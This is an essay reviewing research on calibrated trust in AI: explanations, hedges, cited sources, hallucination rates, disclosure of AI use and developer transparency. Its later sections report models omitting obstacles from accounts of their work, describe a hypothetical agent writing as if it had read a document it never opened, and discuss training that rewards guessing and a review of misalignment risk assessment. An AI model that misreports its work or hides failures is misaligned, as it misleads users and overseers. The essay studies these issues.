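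People might learn which explanations to believe if they found out afterwards which answers had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, which re-analysed the 74 studies in an earlier meta-analysis. Human-AI synergy means that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. They measured it with Hedges' *g*, which here is the pair's performance minus that of the better partner alone, in standard deviations. A negative value means the pair did worse than the better partner alone.

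| | Number of results | Synergy (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference to synergy. Berger and colleagues take this to mean that explanations increase synergy only when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is.

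The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero. Only ten of the 74 studies gave any participants feedback, and none of them varied it experimentally, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for some other reason. The pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for several other differences between the studies, one at a time, but they could adjust only for recorded differences.

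Synergy also doesn't show what the explanations contributed. Bansal and colleagues gave participants feedback after every question, and those who saw explanations did better than either they or the AI would have done alone. This is positive synergy by Berger and colleagues' measure, but people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence did just as well. Researchers would need to vary explanations and feedback separately to tell their effects apart. Ahn and colleagues did this in their speed-dating experiments, where feedback increased reliance more clearly than charts did.

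There is better evidence that people can learn which AI to believe. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players competed in quiz tournaments in teams with AI systems. Each team wrote down its own answer, saw answers and explanations from two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. When the AI teammates disagreed and one was right, teams chose the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% by the end. When a team's own first answer was right, it switched to an AI's wrong answer only 1.7% of the time, though this is the mistake that worries most researchers.

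### When checking is easier than solving

Feedback is often unavailable or comes too late, so an explanation is more useful if it helps a user judge each answer as she receives it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people decide whether to check an answer by weighing the effort against the benefit. They can accept the answer with no effort, use the explanation to check it, or solve the problem themselves. An explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking the answer much easier than solving the problem.

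For example, suppose the tenant thinks the chatbot has a one-in-five chance of being wrong about her carpet, and a mistake would cost her £200. Accepting the answer costs her £40 on average. If she values her time at £15 an hour, spending four hours reading about tenancy law would cost £60, so it isn't worthwhile. An explanation that names a rule she can look up in ten minutes reduces the cost of checking to £2.50. People seldom do this arithmetic, but the theory assumes only that they respond roughly to effort and reward.

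In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For instance, someone who reads an AI's account of a passage still has to read the passage to check it. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why those explanations did not reduce overreliance.

They tested the theory in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a line that showed the route, and when the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall. The researchers found that:

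- The line made no clear difference to overreliance on small and medium mazes, but reduced it on the largest ones, which were 50 squares wide.
- Written directions such as "left, up, right", which people had to trace through the maze themselves, worked no better than having no explanation.
- When the line changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.
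- People overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.
- People put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow, and on explanations of harder mazes.

These results fit the theory well, but mazes are an unusually favourable test of it. A line that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right, and every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A chatbot can give a wrong answer with an explanation that most readers wouldn't find a mistake in.

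Fok and Weld (2023) generalize this idea in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that explanations improve decisions only as far as they let people verify the answer. They compare useful explanations to the solutions of certain mathematical puzzles. Finding a way to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match can take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once.

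Most AI explanations do not help users check whether an answer is right. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that begins by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI wrongly classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlights may faithfully show what influenced the AI, but a reader has to finish the review to discover the mistake. By contrast, a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia saying that Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to verify an answer about his birthplace. Fok and Weld therefore think that, for a single decision, whether an explanation lets users check the answer matters more than whether it is faithful.

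Fok and Weld support the claim with a table of 29 tasks from earlier research. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five of the tasks, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people did as well without the explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and knowing that an explanation had worked may have made them more likely to judge it verifiable.

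Whether people can use an explanation to check an answer also depends on the question. A line through a maze proves that an exit can be reached, but not that it is the nearest one. For that, a user would need to see the shortest route to each exit. The tenant has a similar problem if the chatbot names a rule that favours her but leaves out an exception that favours her landlord. She could confirm everything in the explanation by looking up the rule and still lose the dispute.

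An explanation can also be wrong when the answer is right. A user who finds the mistake may reject a good answer, or she may have to solve the problem herself, so the explanation saves her no time.

### Tests of the theory with language models

If the theory is right, the same reasoning should help more when it is easier to check. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested this with 125 people who looked for mistakes in solutions to school maths problems. People who read ordinary text were correct 73.5% of the time. Those who could step through the same reasoning, with matching colours for the numbers in the problem and the solution, were correct 80.6% of the time. Those who saw a diagram of how each number led to the next were correct 85.6% of the time, and were also about seven seconds faster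 per problem. However, 450 of the 500 solutions in the researchers' pool contained an error, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often people would reject a correct solution.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest success for ordinary written explanations. University students answered ten LSAT questions with access to ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. Students who saw only the answers accepted 62.5% of the right ones and found the correct answer 27.5% of the time when the AI was wrong. For students who also saw the model's explanations, these figures were 89.2% and 47.5%. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for students who saw only the answers and 60% for the AI alone.

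On visual puzzles, however, in which students had to work out the missing picture in a pattern, those who saw a written explanation were no more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer. In a separate experiment with 27 students, explanations of such puzzles raised confidence but not accuracy. Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems. A reader can compare an argument about a passage with the passage itself, but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. This fits the theory, although the experiments also used different AI models.

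The LSAT result seems to conflict with Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations of LSAT answers made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. The difference may come from how the explanations were written. Bansal and colleagues wrote a brief argument for each answer, right or wrong. Cohen and colleagues tested those arguments too, and students who read them scored 55.5%, well below those who read ChatGPT-5's explanations. A model's written reasoning may show where it went wrong, while a person writing a short argument for a wrong answer can leave out the weak point. But Cohen and colleagues' experiment had only 20 students per group, and all of them saw the same four wrong answers. Obvious mistakes in the explanations of just two of those answers could have produced much of the improvement.

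Even when an explanation contains useful evidence, people may judge it by other features. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the explanations in their quiz tournaments. The best predictors that an AI was right were a language model's ratings of how well its explanation showed an understanding of the question and how coherently it reasoned. Players were more influenced by quotations and by wording that resembled the question. Whether the explanation rested on specific evidence from the question was the only feature among the best predictors of both the AI's correctness and its influence on players. Players were also 12% more likely to give up a wrong answer when an explanation cited particular clues. The researchers did not control which explanations players saw, so this may be partly because the AI systems cited clues more often on questions where the right answer was easier to recognise.

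## What stated uncertainty and cited sources do to trust

A chatbot can state its confidence in an answer or cite a source that the user can check, instead of arguing for the answer. In experiments, answers that began with "I'm not sure" made people more accurate but less keen to use the system. Links to good sources helped people reject wrong answers, even though most people never opened one. A more detailed display of evidence lowered researchers' trust in an AI without measurably changing how much of its text they kept. These benefits depend on genuine sources and accurate statements of confidence. Current models differ widely in how often they guess when they lack the answer.

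### What calibrated confidence means

A chatbot's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often its answers are right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 housing questions. It states 90% confidence in 60 of its answers, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 60% confidence in the other 40, of which 24 (60%) are right. It is overconfident by ten points in the first group and calibrated in the second. Weighting each gap by the size of its group gives

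0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 percentage points.

Researchers call this average the *expected calibration error*.

Calibration alone doesn't tell a user which answers to doubt. The same chatbot got 72 of the 100 questions right, so it could state 72% confidence every time and be perfectly calibrated, but the tenant wouldn't learn whether its answer about her carpet was more or less reliable than the others. She also needs the chatbot to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which researchers call discrimination. They measure it with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC is 0.5 for a chatbot that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones and 1 for one that always can.

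*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews earlier measurements and puts the figure at 0.70 to 0.85 for realistic factual questions. That is well above chance, but a model in this range would still have to withhold many correct answers to avoid giving wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right and starts declining to answer whenever its confidence is low. The paper estimates that cutting its error rate from 25% to 5% would eliminate more than half of its correct answers, leaving at most 37 right answers and about two wrong ones.

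### What readers infer from a model's wording

A language model assigns probabilities to the words it might write next, and researchers can use these to work out its confidence in an answer. Users normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much of the model's confidence the text conveys to users. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers with ordinary explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

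On multiple-choice questions, people overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' own confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while people's estimates scored about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than chance. So the models' confidence was a useful guide to which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations mostly failed to convey it.

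A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers were more confident in an answer when the model wrote that it was sure than when it wrote that it was not sure. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although the extra length didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's real confidence. They kept only the ratings where it did, such as those for a "not sure" on an answer to which the model had given a low probability. Readers' estimates in these cases were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. This is a simulation from existing data, because nobody in the experiment used a model whose hedges were consistently accurate. People might pay more attention to hedges if they learned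 that the hedges were informative.

Even in the matched cases, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when they replaced a model's answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps someone who can look it up or ask an expert, but these participants had to pick another option themselves.

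Verbal hedges are also imprecise. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The 16-point gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" is surprising because they mean nearly the same thing, though it may partly be chance. People also relied on the answer 68% of the time when it opened with "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence. They seem to treat an answer without a hedge as fairly confident, so an answer that omits the model's uncertainty can mislead them even if it doesn't express confidence.

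### Hedges in the first person

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) describes an experiment on hedging in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. They could use any resources, including web search. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on four of the eight questions. For two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in general terms ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…").

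| | No AI | AI without hedges | General hedges | First-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Final answer correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 40.1% | 47.8% |
| Willingness to use the AI, from 1 to 5 | not asked | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |

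First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by about nine points compared with an AI that never hedged. The improvement came from questions the AI got wrong, and people did no worse on the ones it got right. General hedges had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system, though they didn't rate its ability or honesty significantly lower. One participant found it too "non-committal" to trust. A developer who judged the hedges by how much people wanted to use the product would remove them, and users would make more mistakes. This AI was wrong half the time, so their reluctance was sensible, but frequent hedging from an accurate system could put people off good advice.

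The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate that an answer was more likely to be wrong. This isolates the effect of the wording, but it probably understates how much accurate hedges could help. In the general group, when the answer was wrong, people were correct 48% of the time if it was hedged and 33% if it wasn't. When the answer was right, hedging lowered their accuracy from 95% to 83%, a drop that a well-calibrated system would mostly avoid.

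First-person hedges may also have made people more careful overall. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group were correct 44% of the time, compared with 33% for people whose AI never hedged. The general group showed no such difference.

People with no AI did best. About 93% of them reported searching the internet, compared with 19% of those whose AI never hedged. So the AI made people do worse partly by replacing a search that would have worked better, and hedges only partly undid this.

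### Sources and visible contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared explanations with links to sources. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, chosen because fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered them correctly. An AI called Theta answered every question, and half its answers were wrong. Each participant saw right and wrong answers in four forms: alone, with an explanation, with three links, and with both. The figures show how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

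| | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People who saw only the answer agreed with Theta more when it was wrong than when it was right, because the questions had surprising answers. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers by six points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by ten.

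The best form depends on how accurate the AI is. Theta was right 50% of the time, and people were correct most often with sources alone (52.6%, against 51.5% with both). If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted its answers at the same rates, they would have been correct 74% of the time with both and 69% with sources alone.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source link, and people opened at least one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked were correct 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so this gap may partly reflect who was more careful to begin with.

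A link can mislead people who don't click it, because its presence alone can make an answer seem credible. Sources raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7 even when Theta was wrong, and some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. A chatbot that cites a page that doesn't exist or doesn't support its answer could gain the same credibility from people who don't check.

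Kim and colleagues also looked at explanations that contradicted themselves. Theta wrote, for example, that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it was not. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that readers notice contradictions more easily than missing steps. But only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not planted them, so those three questions may have been easier to get right.

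Contradictions in a model's explanations are one of the few warning signs that users can spot for themselves. If developers train models to write more consistent explanations without making the answers more accurate, users will lose that warning.

### Showing the evidence for each claim

When an AI's answer links to a whole document, the reader has to find the relevant passage. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits an AI's answer and its source papers into separate claims. It shows which claims in the answer have support, which have none, and which claims from the papers the answer left out.

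They tested PaperTrail on 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, who edited two drafts of about 300 words each, written by a language model, on research into Mars missions. Participants could question the model about four papers. They used PaperTrail for one draft and an ordinary interface for the other, which showed the source text behind an answer when they clicked a citation.

Average trust in the model was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the ordinary interface. The difference is 0.44 standard deviations, and chance alone would rarely produce one so large. To measure reliance, the researchers calculated how much of the draft people kept:

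reliance = 1 − (words changed ÷ length of the longer version).

Someone who replaced 75 words of a 300-word draft would score 0.75. The averages were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With PaperTrail, participants trusted the model less but kept about as much of its text.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. Learning a complicated interface may have distracted people from editing. People may have trusted the interface itself because it was so open, which would have offset their doubts about the model. Or the display may have reassured some people and alarmed others, so the changes in their behaviour cancelled out.

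The first reason has the most support. Participants had about 20 minutes for each task, and over half complained about the lack of time. They also rated PaperTrail as harder to use. "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint," one wrote. The third reason loosely fits another result. With the ordinary interface, people who trusted the model more also kept more of its text (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail there was almost no such link (0.06). Correlations from 26 people are too imprecise to be strong evidence. The researchers didn't test the second reason.

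Their explanation also fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory that people check an answer when checking takes little effort. PaperTrail made checking more thorough, but probably not much quicker. Participants also never learned whether their edits had improved the text, so they had little chance to find out when their doubts were justified.

A participant who checked every claim, found them all correct and left the draft alone would get the same reliance score as one who never read it. The study also didn't measure whether people corrected the claims that were wrong. It shows that displaying evidence can lower trust, but not whether the lower trust was a better match for the model's accuracy.

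### When the evidence is in the same window

People looked at evidence much more often in *Show me the evidence*, the fact-checking experiment in which reported trust had a correlation of 0.425 with following the AI's advice. The 208 participants each saw eight claims, with the AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. They could open two documents beside the verdict without leaving the page, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

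Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Written explanations did not significantly change these rates, although participants who had them opened fewer documents. The researchers credit the documents for participants' good judgement. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group without access to the documents.

Participants who trusted the AI less tended to rely more on the evidence, but the correlation was fairly weak (−0.29). Distrust may lead people to check the evidence, or checking may lead them to distrust the AI when they find that it has misread its documents. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, and their comments support both explanations.

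One set of figures in the paper is hard to reconcile with the rest. Trust correlates positively with following the AI's advice across all participants, but negatively within each of the three groups that saw different explanations. This could happen only if the groups differed a lot in average trust, and the researchers found no such difference. The negative figures average −0.29, so they may be the correlations between trust and using the evidence instead.

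Participants also wanted to know who had written each document, information the researchers had deliberately removed. Some tried to work it out from the style, and treated passages with statistics as more credible. A chatbot could likewise seem more credible when it quotes a number, even one from an unreliable page.

### How often current models guess

Hedges and refusals can help users only if models produce them when they should. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, in which a model can decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs it and publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

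wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined).

Artificial Analysis measures roughly how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. In September 2026, the firm reported that the rate for OpenAI's flagship model had fallen from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In November it reported a rate of 59% for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm had removed the easiest questions from the test in October, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean the newer model guesses more.

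The rate varies widely among other developers' models. In late October it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. At medium effort, Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4%, the lowest in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026).

A low rate doesn't make a model knowledgeable, since one that declined every question would score 0%. The firm therefore also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67, and it answers 79% of the questions correctly. It must therefore get about 79 − 67 = 12% wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly

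12 ÷ (100 − 79) ≈ 57%.

The model with the best net score still guesses more than half the time when it doesn't know the answer. About 12 of every 91 answers it gives are wrong. A model that knew only half the answers and guessed on 4% of the rest would get two of every 52 wrong. The tenant might prefer the second model if she can ask a solicitor about anything it declines to answer, and the first if she has nobody else to ask.

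Under the net score, a right answer gains a point and a wrong one loses a point, so guessing raises the expected score if the chance of being right is above 50%. If a wrong answer would harm the tenant four times as much as a right one would help her, the chatbot should answer only when that chance is above 80%. On a test that counts only right answers, a guess never lowers the score, so developers who train models to do well on such tests may be encouraging them to guess.

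These figures mostly concern what a model can recall, and a chatbot that searches the web may do better. The rate also doesn't show whether the model expressed uncertainty when it gave a wrong answer.

### What developers ask of their models

The largest developers have written rules about honesty and uncertainty. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why, says Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning, and should support people's ability to think for themselves. Anthropic accepts that people will depend on AI for things they can't check, much as they depend on a doctor or an encyclopedia, but wants that trust to respond to how reliable the AI is, which is close to calibrated trust.

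The February 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, says they should express uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does. It ranks a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. A model can't know in advance whether its answer will be right, so the decision to answer also depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one above it, and that depends on what the user has at stake.

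These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and a model trained on them may behave differently. The guessing rates suggest that it does, but they don't test the rules directly, because a wrong answer with a suitable hedge would follow Anthropic's rule on calibration and still count towards the model's hallucination rate. A fairer test would compare the confidence a model expresses to users with how often its answers are right.

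When a model carries out long tasks, users need to know about more than the accuracy of its facts. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) notes that such a model must repeatedly decide whether to act, gather evidence, check its results or ask for help, and argues that poor calibration can affect all of these decisions. Users also need to know what went wrong during the task. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two of its tests the new models omitted obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

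An omission of this kind is harder for a user to catch than an overconfident answer. If the tenant asks an AI agent to compare her tenancy agreement with the law and it can't open the agreement, it may still write a plausible letter from general knowledge. Every statement about the law could be correct and cite a real source, and she would have no reason to suspect that the agent never read her agreement.

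## Telling people that AI was used, and publishing how it was built

Explanations, confidence ratings and cited sources mostly reach the person using the system. Disclosure of AI use also reaches people who only see the finished work, and developers publish documents about their models that anyone can read. In experiments, people who disclosed using AI lost some of their audience's trust. The developers' documents could help people judge the models, but few people can assess them, and the auditors who can assess them have had to leave out much of their evidence.

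Both kinds of transparency can affect trust in the person who used the AI, in the system, or in the company behind it. Suppose the tenant ends her letter by saying that a chatbot helped her write it. Her landlord may trust her less because he suspects she hasn't bothered to learn the law, while his opinion of the chatbot stays the same. If he later read that the company had hidden a poor test result, he might distrust the company but still use its chatbot because it has always worked for him. A survey question about whether people "trust AI" could be measuring any of these attitudes.

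### Trust in people who disclose AI use

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, who included students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. In every experiment, people or organisations that disclosed AI use received less trust than those that did not. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three of the results:

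- Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading.
- Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use.
- Clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less after the designer disclosed it.

For example, a 16% drop would lower students' trust in the professor from 5 out of 7 to 4.2.

Trust still fell when Schilke and Reimann softened the disclosure by saying that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had reviewed its output. It also fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and even when people already knew that AI was involved. A low opinion of AI's work can't easily explain that last result, because people who knew about the AI would have held that opinion before the disclosure.

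When Schilke and Reimann pooled their experiments, they found that people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate lost less trust when told AI was used, but still lost some. Reimann told Ober that even frequent AI users lost trust.

Trust fell further when somebody else revealed the AI use, for example after running the work through an AI detector. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann therefore suggest that being upfront may be the better policy. For someone who cares only about being trusted, that depends on the chance of being found out. Disclosure is better if

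chance of exposure > loss from disclosure ÷ loss from exposure.

Suppose a designer would lose 20% of a client's trust by disclosing that she used AI, and 40% if she hid it and was exposed. On average, disclosing preserves more trust only if the chance of exposure is above one half. She may also think the client has a right to know. An employer could raise the chance of exposure by checking work with AI detectors, which Schilke and Reimann say can motivate people to comply with a disclosure policy. But if a detector mistook human writing for AI writing, someone who had not used AI would suffer the largest loss of trust, the one caused by exposure.

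The experiments measured whether trust falls, not whether it should. Glessmer (2025), in notes on the paper, mentions its comparison of disclosing AI use to declaring a conflict of interest. A doctor who admits to owning shares in a drug company probably should lose some of her patients' trust in her advice about its drugs. Whether students should trust a professor less for grading with AI depends on whether the AI grades as well as the professor would. Disclosure can also lead people to trust the wrong person. If two designers both use AI and only one admits it, the client will tend to trust the less candid one more.

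Research on news has found a similar loss of trust. In two experiments in 2022 with more than 4,000 people, Luca Cian and colleagues found that labelling a story "AI-generated" lowered trust in it by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the story was true or false, so the label didn't help readers tell true stories from false ones. Cian describes the experiments in an article for UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school.

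The same article cites a survey in which 94% of news readers wanted to know when reporters had used AI. Readers can reasonably want information that lowers their trust, since they may want it to help them decide what to doubt.

### Why disclosure lowers trust, and whether the effect is fading

Schilke and Reimann think that disclosing AI use makes a person's work seem less legitimate, meaning less appropriate in its setting. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), they divide this impression into three parts. If a manager tells her team that she used ChatGPT to choose which job applicants to interview, her colleagues may feel that people don't normally hire this way (*typicality*), that she is avoiding effort and responsibility (*commitment*), and that the shortlist doesn't reflect her own judgement (*authenticity*).

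They first analysed written interviews, in which people raised all three concerns. They then ran an experiment in which participants read about someone who did or did not disclose AI use. The results fitted a chain in which disclosure makes the work seem less typical, which makes the person seem less committed, then less authentic, and finally less trustworthy. A second experiment found the same pattern. But this mediation analysis has the same weakness as the one Truss and colleagues used for explanations, because a general bad impression could have lowered all the ratings at once.

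If disclosing AI use lowers trust because using AI feels unusual, the effect should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary. If people mainly object to a lack of effort or sincerity, it could last much longer. Printed verses in greeting cards are ordinary, for example, but people still value a handwritten message more.

There is little evidence yet that the penalty is fading. The 2026 experiments found it again at a time when 20% to 40% of Americans regularly used AI at work, according to surveys that Schilke and Reimann cite. But Schilke and Reimann also ran the earlier experiments, so this was not an independent replication. In an article for UVA Darden, Cian argues that the penalty has not weakened since 2022, but he compares his study of trust in news stories with Schilke and Reimann's studies of trust in people. To find a trend, researchers would need to repeat one experiment with similar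 participants every year or two.

The size of the penalty may also depend on how much work the AI did. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) points out that studies of news have typically tested labels for articles written entirely by AI, whereas journalists use AI to varying degrees and at different stages. An editor who used it to transcribe an interview might lose less trust than those studies imply. She would probably still lose some, since Schilke and Reimann found a drop even for proofreading.

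### How much developers publish

Disclosure by a user says almost nothing about the system itself. For that, people depend on what the developer publishes.

Stanford researchers score this openness from 0 to 100 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers companies that build large general-purpose models. In the 2025 edition, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 13 companies averaged 41. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the three editions so far. Without IBM, the average for the other 12 is about

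(13 × 41 − 95) / 12 = 36.5.

The overall average was 17 points lower than a year earlier but four points higher than in 2023. The researchers made several of the index's criteria stricter and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, which may explain part of the fall. But some developers did publish less. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta released no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4, and that Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 late. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place in 2023 to last and second-to-last in 2025.

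In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, ranked in the middle. The paper suggests that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If openness reliably won users' trust, and trust won customers, they would have a strong incentive to be open. Their behaviour is only weak evidence against that assumption, because they may also fear that competitors would copy them or that critics would use the information in court.

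A high score doesn't show that a model is good, since a developer could earn one by documenting a bad model thoroughly.

### Onora O'Neill's argument

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued long before chatbots that publishing more information does not restore trust by itself. Her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, *A Question of Trust*, concerned public services, professions and the press, which had responded to a supposed crisis of trust with more audits, targets and openness. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

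1. Deception damages trust more than secrecy does. Patients trust doctors who keep secrets, but not doctors who lie to them.
2. Openness reduces secrecy without necessarily reducing deception. People who know that their words will become public may write more evasively.
3. A large amount of information that people can't sort or check leaves them no better able to tell whom to believe.
4. Publishing information therefore supports trust only if people can assess it, for instance by questioning those who produced it and checking what they say.

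In later work, including *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018), O'Neill argues that people should match their trust to how trustworthy others are, and she rejects the aim of simply increasing trust. To do this, people need evidence of whether someone is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. This is close to calibrated trust, though she is more concerned with people and institutions than with machines.

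She also notes that institutions can give evidence that they are trustworthy by making themselves vulnerable to the people they serve. A shop that takes back goods without question loses money if they are bad, and a customer can understand that without knowing how the goods were made. An AI company could similarly promise to compensate users harmed by wrong answers about tenancy law, and the tenant would learn more from that promise than from a technical paper.

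The second step is the most doubtful. Some officials surely write evasively when they expect publication, but publication can also deter lies, because one well-informed reader may expose a lie that others would miss. Few people read the results of drug trials, but regulators and other scientists protect patients by finding mistakes in them. On this view, the tenant doesn't need to assess a developer's documents herself if somebody competent does.

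O'Neill could accept much of this reply. In her lectures she called for "intelligent accountability", in which informed and independent people judge an institution's work instead of checking whether it has met its targets. The public would then need some way to assess those people.

### Whether auditors can assess AI on the public's behalf

AI companies have adopted a version of this reply. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Instead, Anthropic gives outside evaluators deep access to its information and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

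Few users could assess Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for themselves. The report, published in August, is 186 pages long. One section uses eight numbered claims to argue that catastrophe from misalignment, meaning an AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend, is unlikely. Most users have no way to judge a supporting claim that the models' training processes were somewhat unlikely to have produced widespread misalignment without Anthropic noticing.

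METR, which also tested reasoning traces with complicated hints, reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed with Anthropic that their best guess was a low risk as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

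That last doubt matters because a reassuring result means little if it would have appeared anyway. Suppose a reader starts out 80% sure that the risk is low. She hears of an assessment that reports low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 50% of the time when it is high. After a report of low risk, she should be

(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 88%

sure. If the assessment missed a high risk only 5% of the time, the same report would make her about 99% sure.

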